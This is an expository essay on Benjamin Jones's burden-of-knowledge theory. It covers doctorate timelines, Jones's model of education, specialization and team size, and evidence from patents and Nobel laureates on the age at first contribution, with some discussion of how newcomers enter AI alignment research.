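# The burden of knowledge and the length of training in science and alignment research

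## What counts as training and as an independent contribution

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount that newcomers to a field must learn before they can do new work. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that as results accumulate, each generation has to train longer or specialize more narrowly, and relies more on teams. If he is right, an old field should take longer to enter than a young one. AI alignment research, technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, is a young field. Some people enter it through a short apprenticeship (weeks or months of supervised research training), and others first spend several years on a doctorate. Comparing the two routes requires defining training and deciding how to tell when it has ended.

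### A physicist of the 1920s and a physicist today

Werner Heisenberg entered the University of Munich in October 1920, and the theorist Arnold Sommerfeld admitted him to his advanced seminar. Heisenberg submitted his first paper on 17 December 1921, according to the American Institute of Physics' *A Brief Chronology*. He finished his doctorate in July 1923, at 21. The institute's *University Student* gives three years as the record time for the degree. In July 1925 he finished the paper that opened the way to quantum mechanics, and in 1927, at 25, he became Germany's youngest full professor.

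American universities awarded 1,932 physics doctorates in 2024. The median recipient was 29.6 years old and had finished college 7.0 years earlier, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Physical sciences research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*, a table from the US government's annual survey of new doctorates. German students in Heisenberg's day entered university at roughly the level of an American third-year undergraduate, so a fair comparison includes the American's last two years of college. The American total is then about nine years, compared with three for Heisenberg.

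The comparison overstates how early people finished in the 1920s, because it sets a record-breaker against a median. Still, very few people now finish anywhere near as early as he did. Of the 5,124 physical scientists who received American doctorates in 2024 and reported a birth year, 0.8%, or about 40, were 25 or younger, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*. These figures don't show why people finish later now. Physicists may need the extra years to learn what they must know, or universities may keep them longer for other reasons.

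### The research frontier

The research frontier is the limit of what people know in a field, where new contributions start. Jones begins from the observation that nobody is born there. Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs. Equipment passes easily from one generation to the next, because a university that buys a telescope owns all of it at once. Human capital, the knowledge and skill inside a person, can't be bought and handed over this way. Libraries store results, but people still have to read and understand them. Each person starts with little and absorbs information at a limited rate, so training takes up a large part of life.

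In a companion study, *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) uses letters to illustrate how much innovators must learn. Suppose they must know A, B and C to attack D, the current frontier. Once somebody solves D, the next cohort may have to learn A, B, C and D before it can do anything new. But if D makes A and B unnecessary, the next cohort has less to learn, and Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, connect unusual age patterns among physicists with the arrival of quantum mechanics.

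There is also more than one way to train in a field. *The Sad Story of Heisenberg's Doctorate*, from the American Institute of Physics, recounts how Heisenberg's doctoral examination became a dispute over this. Wilhelm Wien, the professor of experimental physics, insisted that every physicist, including theorists, be fully prepared in experiment. Heisenberg had used a Fabry-Perot interferometer, a device for observing the interference of light, in Wien's laboratory course, but he could not derive its resolving power, or that of a telescope or a microscope. He also could not explain how a storage battery works. Wien saw no reason to pass him, but Sommerfeld thought him brilliant, and the two settled on a III, equivalent to a C.

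Depth of knowledge is how much a person must learn to cover everything known in one area, up to its frontier. Breadth of expertise is the share of that knowledge one person has mastered. Wien wanted Heisenberg to have breadth, but Heisenberg reached the frontier without it. So a teacher can require newcomers to know much more than their own work needs. The gap in Heisenberg's knowledge did cause him trouble, though. His 1927 paper on the uncertainty principle used an imaginary microscope as its main illustration, and Niels Bohr had to correct his treatment of it.

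### The stages of a scientific career

The usual scientific career runs from undergraduate study to a doctorate, then postdoctoral work, then a post directing one's own research. Undergraduates mostly learn settled results. *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, defines a research doctorate as a degree that requires a dissertation or an equivalent project, prepares students to make original intellectual contributions, and does not chiefly lead to the practice of a profession. In practice, the student learns to find a question that is open and answerable, work on it for years with an uncertain outcome, and defend the answer before people who know the area. Because the dissertation is meant to be a contribution in itself, the doctorate includes both training and a first piece of original research, which makes it hard to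 use as a dividing line between the two.

Statisticians can measure the length of a doctorate from several starting points. Physicists who received doctorates in 2024 took a median of 7.0 years from the bachelor's degree, 6.3 from the start of graduate school and 6.0 from the start of the doctoral programme. Time to degree means the years from the start of graduate school to the doctorate, so here it is 6.3. Someone who works in industry for three years between college and graduate school is three years older when she receives the doctorate, but her time to degree is the same.

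After the doctorate, many scientists take a postdoctoral position, a temporary research job under a senior scientist. Among the 33,765 people who received American doctorates in 2024 and had definite plans in the United States, 39% were going to such positions, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* (2005) described postdoctoral training as almost a requirement in biomedicine, and complained that many of the positions resembled employment more than training. Most postdocs were paid from research grants awarded to someone else, and some had to spend all their time on that person's plan. The committee behind the report wanted to limit postdoctoral training to five years, preferably closer to three, and thought ten years enough for graduate and postdoctoral training together.

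The last stage is an independent post, such as an assistant professorship. A straight path from student to professor is a simplification even for biomedicine. The National Research Council treated that path as the former pattern and depicted the current one as a complex network of routes.

Heisenberg went through all of these stages. He spent the four years between his doctorate and his professorship as Max Born's assistant in Göttingen, as a visiting fellow with Bohr in Copenhagen and then as a lecturer in Bohr's institute. His breakthrough came in the middle of this period, more than two years before his professorship, which shows that a researcher can think independently years before holding an independent position.

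### What makes a contribution independent

An independent contribution is new work whose question and main ideas come from the researcher rather than from a supervisor. The National Research Council committee similarly defined an independent investigator as someone with freedom of thought, meaning the freedom to define the problem, to choose or develop the best approach to it, or both. Under this definition, an independent investigator may work alone, lead a group or be one expert among several in a consortium, and need not have a laboratory or a grant.

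The committee's "or both" sets a lower bar than a definition that requires both the question and the ideas, and Heisenberg's dissertation meets only the lower one. Sommerfeld proposed the topic, the point at which a smoothly flowing fluid turns turbulent, which came from his contract with a company channelling the river Isar through Munich. Heisenberg supplied the approach and 59 pages of mathematics, and reached an approximate solution. Sommerfeld said he would have given the problem to none of his other pupils. Heisenberg's first paper on the atom, which he wrote as a student in Sommerfeld's seminar, broke with principles that his elders accepted. On the stricter definition, that paper perhaps has a better claim to independence than his dissertation.

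Most doctoral students face the same ambiguity, though they have usually accomplished less. A student who successfully answers a question from a supervisor's grant has demonstrated skill, but not yet the ability to choose the question.

### How researchers date the end of training

No one records when a person becomes able to contribute alone, so researchers use a dated event near that point. An event that always comes two years late does little harm to a study of trends because the constant error cancels out, but an error that grows or shrinks over time distorts the trend.

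**Age at doctorate** is the easiest measure to find. Jones found the age at highest degree for 93% of the Nobel Prize winners in his data, and in 96% of those cases the degree was a doctorate. *Age and Great Invention* calls the doctorate the most obvious boundary between training and research, but only an approximate one. It comes too late in that candidates begin the original research it requires well before the award. It comes too early for anyone who goes on to years of postdoctoral work, and if that stage lengthens, age at doctorate will understate the growth of training. Age at doctorate also depends on when people start. In 2024, the median age of new American doctorate recipients was 39.7 in education and 29.3 in mathematics and statistics, probably because many education students had worked first rather than because the frontier of their field takes ten more years to reach.

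**Age at first invention**, the age at which a person first appears on a patent, has the advantage of recording something the person produced. Jones had data on 2.9 million American patents from 1963 to 1999, but inventors' names only from 1975 and no birth dates. He searched for names and postal codes on a public website of birthdays and found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors, which he acknowledges is not a random sample. Because the names start in 1975, someone who patented in 1970 and again in 1976 would look like a first-time inventor. To avoid this, Jones counted only people who first appeared after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35, so the average excludes anyone who finishes training at 36.

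The date of a first patent also includes the time the first invention took. Jones answers that the gaps between an inventor's successive patents are short and do not lengthen over time, so the age at first patent should follow the end of education closely. That is reasonable, but the gap before a first patent may behave differently from later gaps, because a beginner has to find a job and learn how a company works. It is also unclear whose idea a patent was when it lists several inventors, and some fields, including most of pure mathematics, produce almost no patents.

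**The first paper as lead author** comes closest to what people usually mean by a first contribution. In much of laboratory science, the person who did most of the work is listed first and the head of the laboratory last. Mathematicians, many economists and the large particle physics collaborations list authors alphabetically, so the measure does not work in every field. Even in fields where author order does identify the lead author, that person may have carried out a supervisor's idea.

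American biomedicine long used a researcher's **first grant of their own** as the official test of independence. Researchers counted as independent once they held a tenure-track post and had won a first R01, the main National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant for an individual investigator's project. The 2005 committee called that definition outdated because it left out researchers off the tenure track, people without their own laboratories and members of large teams. The committee also attributed long training periods and the demand for preliminary data from applicants to NIH policies and the available money. The age at first grant can therefore rise even when researchers don't have more to learn than before, which makes it an unreliable measure of learning.

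**Prize-winning work** provides dates for contributions going back a century. Committees often wait decades to award a prize, so Jones used biographies to find the year in which each winner did the key research. He found it for all but 3 of 547 Nobel laureates. In the quarter of cases where the citation covered several contributions, he took the middle year. He added 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology, partly in case prize committees had come to favour older people.

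A person's greatest work is seldom their first, so Jones needs a model to infer the start of a career from its peak. In the model, the chance that a great discovery comes from someone of a given age depends on how many people of that age there are and on their average potential, L₁(a) × L₂(a). L₁(a) is the share who have finished their education by age a, and L₂(a) is how productive people are at that age once they have finished. If great work by people in their twenties becomes rarer than the population figures would predict, while output in middle age does not change, Jones attributes the change to later starts. Separating L₁ from L₂ relies on his stated assumption that the length of a person's education is unrelated to talent, effort or health. Heisenberg, with the fastest doctorate and one of the greatest discoveries of his time, does not fit this assumption well. He is only one case,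 but quick students may well be better researchers in general.

The signs can occur years apart, as they did for Heisenberg. He submitted his first paper at 20, received his doctorate at 21, did his prize-winning work at 23 and became a professor at 25. These events span five years, longer than his entire university education, which took three.

### Alignment research

Alignment researchers do several kinds of work, and a newcomer needs different preparation for each. Many run experiments on trained models. For example, they might train a language model in a way that could teach it to deceive, test whether it does, and then try to remove the habit. Others work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A model computes its answers with very large arrays of numbers, and these researchers look for patterns in the numbers that correspond to something a person can name, then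 change the patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Theorists define terms and prove results, for instance about when a weaker judge could rely on the arguments of two stronger AI systems that debate each other. An experimenter needs programming skill and access to models and computing power, while a theorist may need years of mathematics but little equipment. Some of the usual signs of a first contribution fit this field poorly. Patents are a poor guide because most results are published as papers and online posts, and a researcher employed by an AI company may never apply for a grant. The date of the first paper as lead author is probably the most usable measure, though it still leaves doubt about whether the question came from the newcomer or the mentor.

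## How accumulating knowledge changes training, specialization and teamwork

How long a newcomer takes to reach a first paper depends on how much there is to learn and how much of it she decides to learn. Jones built an economic model of that decision. In the model, contrary to what the phrase "burden of knowledge" suggests, a growing stock of knowledge doesn't always make people specialize, and people in deep fields don't end up with more education than people in shallow ones.

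### The choice of a career

Everyone in the model chooses at birth to become either a production worker or an innovator, and nobody can switch later. Production workers need no education and start earning immediately. Their wages rise with the economy's productivity, but with a delay, because firms pay the owner of a patented idea the whole value of the extra output until the patent expires. Innovators pay for an education and then live on the royalties from their ideas.

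The model assumes that nobody has a special talent or vocation, so people choose between production work and research by lifetime income. The two careers therefore pay the same once innovators have covered the cost of their education. If research paid better, more of the next generation would go into it. They would duplicate one another's work, and fewer production workers would remain to use each idea, so royalties would fall until the advantage disappeared.

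An innovator also has to decide what to learn. Jones divides the economy into areas of application, such as airplanes or drugs, each of which requires its own types of knowledge. For airplanes these include fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and material science. He arranges an area's types of knowledge around a circle with a circumference of 1. A circle is convenient because it has no edge, so no position on it is better than another unless it is less crowded. The depth of knowledge, D, is the amount there is to learn around the whole circle. The innovator picks a starting point and learns everything within a distance b around the circle from there, where b is her breadth of expertise. If b is 0.25, she has mastered a quarter of the knowledge in her area.

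She has then learned an amount b × D, and her education costs

E = (bD)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how quickly the cost rises with the amount learned. If ε is 1, twice as much knowledge costs twice as much, and if ε is 2, it costs four times as much. E stands for money or effort, not years, though years come in later. Raising both sides to the power 1/ε gives E^(1/ε) = bD, and dividing by D gives the breadth that a given education buys:

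b = E^(1/ε) / D

So if the field becomes deeper and people spend no more on education, each of them covers a smaller share of it.

### How ideas arrive and who carries them out

After her education, the innovator has ideas at random moments. Their average rate is

rate = A × X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

A measures how promising her area is. X is the productivity of the whole economy, and χ (chi) determines whether past progress makes new ideas easier to find (χ above zero) or harder (χ below zero). L is the number of innovators who chose the same spot on the circle. Because they partly duplicate each other's work, a larger L lowers each person's rate of new ideas, by an amount that depends on σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of people at one spot halves each person's rate. β (beta) is positive, so people with broader knowledge have more ideas. Jones argues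 that someone who knows more facts, theories and methods can combine them in more ways.

More learning may not always help. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) finds that teams with a larger share of beginners, meaning authors with no earlier publication, produced more disruptive papers, roughly those that later researchers cite without also citing the older work behind them. The pattern held across team sizes. The paper's explanation is that beginners have not yet absorbed the orthodoxy of their field. This finding counts against a positive β but doesn't refute it, because a first-time author may already have studied for several years, experienced teammates may supply the knowledge she lacks, and producing more disruptive papers doesn't necessarily mean producing more ideas.

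In the model, carrying out an idea requires a team that collectively knows everything on the circle. An innovator who covers the whole circle can work alone, while one who covers half of it needs a colleague for the other half. Since b = E^(1/ε)/D, the smallest possible team has 1/b = D/E^(1/ε) members, rounded up to a whole number. The model assumes that forming a team costs nothing and that the person who had the idea keeps all the profit. Jones admits that sharing the profit would complicate matters, because people might then broaden their expertise partly to claim a larger share from their teammates.

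His example of such a team is the one that created the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world at the time who knew how.

In a 2005 version of the model, Jones let each idea require a random stretch k of the circle of knowledge rather than all of it. The team size is then k/b, rounded up, so a broad innovator can carry out some of her ideas alone. In an extension of this version, narrower people have narrower ideas. If each innovator's expertise and the knowledge her typical idea requires both shrink by half, her team stays the same size. Teams grow only if the knowledge required shrinks more slowly than the expertise, so specialists who ask narrower questions could go on working alone.

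### When deeper knowledge makes people narrower

Suppose ε is 1, so that the education required is proportional to the amount learned. In one generation, the depth of knowledge is 10 and each innovator gets 5 units of education. Each covers 5/10, or half, of the circle and needs one colleague to cover the rest. In a later generation, the depth is 16 and each innovator gets 6 units. Each covers 6/16, or 0.375, of the circle. Covering the whole circle takes 1/0.375, or about 2.7, innovators, so they need teams of three. The later innovators know more than their predecessors did, but a smaller share of what there is to know.

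The outcome changes if the field deepens more slowly. The table keeps the later generation's education at 6 and varies the depth.

| Case (ε = 1) | Depth D | Education E | Breadth b | 1/b | Team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Later generation, depth up 10% | 11 | 6 | 0.545 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Later generation, depth up 20% | 12 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Later generation, depth up 60% | 16 | 6 | 0.375 | 2.67 | 3 |

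When depth rises by only 10%, the later generation is broader than the earlier one, even though it has more to learn. Whether people specialize depends on which grows faster, depth or education, so we need to know why education grows.

The answer comes from how the innovator chooses b. Her lifetime royalties are P × b^β, where P collects everything other than her own breadth, such as the number of competitors and the size of the market. She chooses b to make

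P × b^β − (bD)^ε

as large as possible. A 1% increase in breadth raises her royalties by about β% and her education cost by about ε%. At the best choice the gain equals the extra cost, so

β × royalties = ε × E

The innovator therefore spends a fixed share of her royalties, β/ε, on education, whatever her field or generation. If β is 0.5 and ε is 1, the share is one half, so an innovator who earns royalties of 10 spends 5 on education and keeps 5. This holds only if β is smaller than ε. Otherwise broader knowledge would keep earning back its cost, and she would have no reason to stop learning.

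Over a lifetime, an innovator must keep as much as a production worker earns, and that income grows at the same rate as productivity. Education spending therefore grows at that rate too. Jones says explicitly that it would do so even if the knowledge frontier stood still, because education pays better in a richer economy, so longer training alone is not evidence of a rising burden of knowledge.

To complete the race, the model ties depth to productivity with an exponent δ (delta): D is proportional to X^δ. When productivity rises by 1%, depth rises by about δ%. Education spending rises by 1%, which buys about 1/ε% more knowledge. Breadth therefore changes by about (1/ε − δ)%, and people become narrower only if

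δ > 1/ε

In the worked example, education spending rose by 20%, so productivity must have risen by 20% too. With ε equal to 1, people become narrower only if depth grows by more than 20%. It grew by 60%, which makes δ about 2.6. If ε were 2, a 20% increase in spending would add only 9.5% to people's knowledge, and a 10% increase in depth would be enough to make them slightly narrower. δ can also be negative, if new ideas replace or simplify old ones. Breadth then grows faster than it would from education alone.

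The test for a rising burden of knowledge is whether people both study more and specialize more. Jones argues that if the frontier were no further away, people with more education should have broader expertise. He finds both trends in his patent data, along with larger teams.

In a 2005 extension, Jones models education as taking α × ln(bD) years, where bD is the amount of knowledge learned and α is a constant that converts learning into years. Going from 5 units of knowledge to 6 adds about 0.18 × α years. Training still lengthens from one generation to the next, and the extra years leave a smaller part of life for having ideas.

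### Why people in deep and shallow fields train equally

In the model, researchers in a deeper field don't study longer than researchers of the same generation in a shallower one. For example, with ε equal to 1, innovators in a field with a depth of 10 and innovators in a field with a depth of 20 both have an education level of 5. Those in the shallower field cover half of their circle and work in pairs, while those in the deeper field cover a quarter and work in fours.

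This follows from the fixed share. Education takes the same share of income everywhere, and income is the same everywhere because newcomers go wherever it is higher. So education must be the same too. The number of people in each field does the adjusting. Jones derives the ratio between two fields, 1 and 2, as

L₁/L₂ = [(A₁/A₂) × (D₂/D₁)^β]^(1/σ)

If a shallow field and a deep field are equally promising, and β and σ are both 0.5, the shallow field attracts twice as many innovators. Each of them has twice the breadth of an innovator in the deep field, which multiplies her rate of ideas by about 1.41, but she also has twice as many competitors, which divides it by the same factor. She therefore has ideas as often as someone in the deep field and earns the same.

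This result depends on crowding. Suppose people were assigned to the two fields in equal numbers and could not move. Using the same β and ε, and starting from the income that supports an education of 5 in the shallow field, an innovator in the deep field would choose an education of only 2.5. She would cover an eighth of the circle and need a team of eight. Each bit of breadth takes her twice as much education, so research pays her less and she chooses less education. When people can move, some leave the deep field or never enter it, and those who remain have less competition. Their income rises until an education of 5 is worthwhile for them too.

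A promising field works the same way. If A doubles in one field and σ is 0.5, the field attracts four times as many people, each with the same income, education and breadth as before. In the model, neither the difficulty nor the promise of a field affects how much its members study. This fits the patent data, in which inventors start at about the same age in very different technologies.

The result needs several assumptions, and some of them are strong:

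- People choose their field freely before they train, and they know what each field pays.
- They have the same ability and the same tastes, and they can borrow to pay for their education.
- β, ε and σ are the same in every field, so a year of study is as useful to a drug researcher as to an aircraft designer.
- Extra people in a field reduce each other's output, so that entry can equalize incomes.
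- The economy is growing steadily, with the workforce of each field growing at the same rate as the population.

Real fields violate most of these assumptions to some degree. University departments admit a limited number of students, and some people would study pure mathematics even for half the pay. If talented people prefer deep fields, or if a professional body limits entry, incomes and education need not become equal across fields. The assumption of steady growth matters most for a young field. A new area can open faster than people can train for it, and for a while its members may earn more than others or reach the frontier with less study.

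Another simplification is that innovators learn everything at the start of life. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) instead model researchers who divide their time throughout their careers between producing new knowledge and absorbing what others produce. In this model, knowledge advances faster as the community grows, but less than proportionally, and researchers do better by spending more of their time absorbing. The burden comes from the number of colleagues, not from the accumulated stock of knowledge. If this is right, people in a popular field must keep studying long after they finish training, and age at first contribution would not measure that part of the burden.

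### The burden of knowledge and the supply of good ideas

Narrower innovators have fewer ideas each, so a rising burden slows the economy. In the model the growth rate of productivity, g, settles at

g = (1 − σ) × n / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where n is the growth rate of the population, and so of the number of researchers. If n were zero, growth would stop. The burden of knowledge appears in the term β(δ − 1/ε), which is positive when people become narrower over time, and a larger denominator means slower growth.

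Economists have a rival explanation for slow growth, called fishing out, in which each good idea found makes the remaining ones harder to find. The formula represents this with a negative χ. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and σ is 0.5. With constant breadth and χ at zero, productivity grows by 1.5% a year. If χ stays at zero but β is 0.5, ε is 1 and δ is 2, the burden adds 0.5 to the denominator, and growth falls to 1%. Growth also falls to 1% if breadth is constant and χ is −0.5, so economists can't use the growth record to distinguish the two cases.

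In the burden case, each researcher's breadth shrinks by 1% a year and teams have to grow, while in the fishing-out case breadth and team size stay the same. The remedies also differ, since better teaching would help researchers reach the frontier sooner but would not replenish the supply of ideas. Jones treats the two explanations as compatible.

Recent data on scientists only partly fit the burden-of-knowledge model. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), which covers 38,285 papers, finds that team size grew by about 37% from 2010 to 2022, while papers remained concentrated on narrow topics and the range of knowledge they cited stayed stable or became modestly broader. The paper interprets this as specialists pooling what they know. But in the model, teams grow because individuals become narrower, so if their focus only stayed as narrow as before, teams would stay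 the same size. Something else may therefore explain part of the growth.

There is now a dispute over whether research has become less productive at all. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones (Charles Jones, a different economist) and colleagues, measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. To keep doubling the density of computer chips on schedule, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay that disputes the paper's conclusion, calculates this as a fall in research productivity of about 7% a year. The essay also recounts the results for farming, where crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009 while research on them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

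The OECD's summary of the debate treats the choice of metric as the central issue. If a team of fixed size raises a field's yield by one bushel per acre each year, the yield grows by 2% a year at 50 bushels and 1% at 100. The team discovers as much as before, but its research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has halved. The same happens in Benjamin Jones's model, where each idea adds a fixed amount to productivity. As productivity rises, growth per researcher would fall even if each researcher had as many ideas as ever. The measure is reasonable for anyone interested in percentage growth in living standards, but a decline in it does not establish that either accumulating knowledge or a shortage of ideas caused it.

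Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore measure ideas separately from growth, using patents. They find that US firms' patents per unit of research input increased on average over 45 years. Firms that patent more still grow faster, by about as much as before, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. Asterisk reports from the 2025 version that the ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% at the average firm after 1977, though the ratio varies too much to be sure the increase is real. Breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar. The Asterisk essay attributes the slowdown to markets, in which less productive firms have kept customers that better firms should have won.

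These findings fit poorly with part of the earlier argument. In 2005 Jones noted that patents per American research worker had fallen by about half since 1975, and he suggested that larger teams explained the decline. But teams in his data grew by about a third, which would by itself reduce patents per person by only about a quarter. Fort and colleagues measure patents relative to research inputs, averaged across firms, and this can rise while the national number of patents per worker falls. Firms may also file more patents for the same amount of invention than they used to, although the increase in breakthrough patents makes that less likely to be the full explanation.

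*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, also finds that the returns to research spending rose sharply. It attributes the weak growth to innovations becoming obsolete faster as rivals overtake them. Faster obsolescence might reduce the burden of knowledge if engineers no longer have to learn the methods that rivals have replaced. But the principles behind a product can remain essential after it loses its market, so commercial obsolescence is a poor guide to what newcomers can skip.

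The evidence from scientific papers is also unsettled. Park and colleagues found that papers have become less disruptive over time. The press article *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes a critique by Alexander Petersen and colleagues. They argue that as researchers publish more, there is more work to cite, which alone should lower the average disruption score. After reanalysing the data, they claimed that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

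If Fort and colleagues are right, the burden of knowledge has not reduced the number of inventions from a given research effort, or something else has made up for it, such as better tools or richer opportunities (a positive χ). People could still have become more specialized, because the condition for that, δ > 1/ε, doesn't contain χ. A plentiful supply of ideas is therefore compatible with long training and large teams.

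## Evidence that first contributions come later

If newcomers have more to learn than their predecessors did, they should make their first contributions later in life. Jones looked for this delay among ordinary American inventors and, in *Age and Great Invention*, among the people behind the most celebrated discoveries of the twentieth century. A delay would not prove that the burden of knowledge is growing, because in his model people also study longer when the economy is richer. But if people still started as early as ever, it would be hard to argue that accumulated knowledge had lengthened their training.

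### Age at first patent

Jones's estimate for ordinary inventors comes from 6,541 people who first appeared in the patent records between 1985 and 1999, when they were 25 to 35 years old. Their average age at first appearance was 31.0, and it rose by 0.66 years per decade (probably between 0.5 and 0.8, allowing for sampling error). The rise is almost the same when Jones adjusts for technology, the type of organisation that owned the patent and team size. When he splits the inventors among 36 technologies, age rises in 29 of them, but the rise is statistically significant in only 12.

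The way he found their birthdays may have selected people who differ from other inventors. The website he used needed a name and a postal code, and a patent almost never shows an inventor's postal code if the inventor has already signed the rights over to someone else, as most company employees have by the time the patent is granted. The inventor still held the rights in 98% of the patents with postal codes, compared with 22% of all American patents. Only 30% of American inventors had a postal code on any patent, and the website gave a unique match for a quarter of those. Its records probably came mainly from state motor vehicle departments, which differ in what they disclose, so the odds of a match also depended on where an inventor lived.

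That left Jones with 7.5% of American inventors, all of whom had at least one patent that was not assigned to an employer. Scientists who patent only through a company are missing, and they may be the people who train longest. Jones replies that companies and similar organisations owned 66% of the matched inventors' other patents, close to the 73% for American patents in general. This suggests that the matched inventors did fairly typical work, but it can't show that age rose at the same rate among the people he could not match.

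Limiting the sample to ages 25 to 35 also affects the estimate. If everyone started inventing a year later, people who would have started at 35 would drop out of the sample, and people who would have started at 24 would enter it. The average age in the sample would not change if starting ages were spread evenly, and would rise by less than a year if they followed a bell curve. So the figure of 0.66 may well understate a general delay. However, Jones found no rise in windows that began at 35, so his evidence concerns people who start young. Many inventors start later. According to *The age of invention*, a Brandeis University news report on a later study, 22% of first-time patent filers were over 50, although some of them may have patented before the study's records began.

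### Inventors after 2000

The later study, *Invention and the Life Course* (Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman, 2021), reaches a different result for recent years. It uses patents granted from 1976 to 2018 and includes ages for about 1.5 million American inventors, roughly four-fifths of the total. The researchers found these ages by searching online directories by name, city and state. Because the search did not need a postal code, they could include people who patented only through an employer.

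In *The Age of Invention* (2021), Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman report that inventors with more than one patent typically received their first in their early 30s in 1996–2005 and in their mid-20s in the following decade. They describe this as the opposite of the trend that the burden of knowledge predicts, and they offer two possible explanations. The patent office may have lowered its standards, which would let young people succeed earlier. Or larger teams may have made it easier for a young person to get onto a patent, since the researchers give every team member full credit.

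Larger teams look like a weak explanation for the lower age at first patent. In Jones's sample, each additional team member was associated with a first patent only about 0.06 years earlier, so larger teams could not have lowered the typical age by several years unless the effect had become much stronger. Lower standards are harder to rule out. The way Kaltenberg and colleagues count may also contribute, because they include only people with at least two patents, and someone who first patented in 2014 had only about four years to obtain a second. If people who start young tend to patent again sooner, those who first patented recently and qualify will be younger than everyone who first patented recently.

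Matching errors add some uncertainty, particularly for common names. The directories disagreed about the age in about 9% of cases, and even when they agree, the match can be to a different person with the same name and town. But Kaltenberg and colleagues found that their chance of finding an inventor's age varied very little with the year of the patent, so missing inventors are unlikely to have produced the fall.

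A drop of around five years within a decade is more than seven times as fast as the rise that Jones measured. Newcomers are unlikely to have suddenly had five years less to learn, so the recent figures probably reflect changes in who gets named on patents. If so, such changes could also have contributed to the slower rise before 2000. Kaltenberg and colleagues also find that a substantial number of inventors first patent in their 40s or later, and warn against treating the first patent as the start of a professional career. Jones's figure is therefore reasonable evidence of a delay among young inventors between 1985 and 1999, but not evidence that the delay has continued.

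### Age and the depth of a technology

Among the first-time inventors aged 23 to 33 whom Jones compared, average age differed little between knowledge-heavy technologies and simpler ones. The overall average was 29.3, and in 31 of the 36 technologies the average was between 29 and 30. It was 29.5 in nuclear and X-ray technology and 29.1 in furniture and house fixtures. The highest average, 31.1 in agriculture, food and textiles, comes from only 12 people. Biotechnology, at 30.5, is the most plausible exception, but that figure comes from only 48 people.

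Jones also measured depth directly. Every patent cites earlier patents, which cite others in turn, so he counted all the patents in the resulting tree and took the logarithm to keep a few enormous trees from dominating. He then compared each tree with those of other patents from the same year. In his largest estimate, an inventor whose first patent has a tree one standard deviation larger than average is about 0.1 years (five to six weeks) older. He found no relationship for inventors aged 25 to 35. He concludes that any link between depth and age is weak at most.

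The result matches his model, in which people in deep fields study as long as people in shallow fields and specialize more. But the age limits again partly explain it. The averages include only people aged 23 to 33, so they must fall in that range even for a technology that many people enter at 40. The true differences between technologies could be larger than the table suggests. The trees are also incomplete, because the data contain no citations from patents granted before 1975, and measuring depth imprecisely tends to make its effect look smaller. If engineers in every technology take degrees of similar length, they would also start at similar ages, whatever the reason for that length.

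### Nobel laureates and great inventors

The patent data cover only a few decades, and most patents describe minor inventions. Jones's data on Nobel laureates and almanac inventors reach back much further. The laureates won prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics. The inventors include Frank Whittle (the jet engine), Virginia Apgar (the health score for newborns) and Steve Wozniak (early personal computers).

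Great achievements in one's twenties were never the norm. Across the century, people in their 30s made 42% of great achievements, people in their 40s made 30%, and people over 50 made 14%. Only 7% came at 26 or younger. The average age was 38.6 for laureates and 39.0 for great inventors, and both averages rose over time. The table gives these trends in years per century, along with the trends for laureates' degrees and for ordinary inventors.

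| Event | People | Period | Rise per century | Rise after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates' prize-winning work | 544 | 1873–1998 | 5.8 years | 7.8 years |
| Great inventors' achievements | 286 | 1900–1991 | 4.9 years | 8.2 years |
| Nobel laureates' highest degrees | 505 | 1858–1990 | 4.1 years | 4.4 years |
| Ordinary inventors' first patents | 6,541 | 1985–1999 | 6.6 years | 6.9 years |

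For laureates and great inventors, the adjustment compares people from the same field and country. For ordinary inventors, it accounts for technology, ownership and team size. The adjusted rises for great achievements are larger than the unadjusted ones because, over the century, more of the achievements came from fields and countries where people do great work young, which held the overall average down. The last row extrapolates a 15-year trend to a century, so its similarity to the other rows may be partly luck.

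### An older population or a later start

The average age at great achievement can rise even if no one starts later. Suppose a field has 100 researchers aged 30 and 100 aged 50, and a 30-year-old is twice as likely as a 50-year-old to make a great discovery. Two-thirds of the discoveries then come from 30-year-olds, and the average discoverer is 36.7. If the population ages to 50 researchers aged 30 and 150 aged 50, the 30-year-olds make only 40% of the discoveries and the average rises to 42. If there are instead still 100 of each, but half of the 30-year-olds are in training and make no discoveries, the average rises to 40. Both changes raise the average, so we need to know how many people of each age there were to tell them apart.

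Jones obtained those numbers from American censuses and therefore limited his main analysis to 294 American-born laureates and inventors. The chance that a discovery in year t came from someone of age a is

Pr(a, t) = p(a, t) × x(a, t) / (the sum of p × x over all ages)

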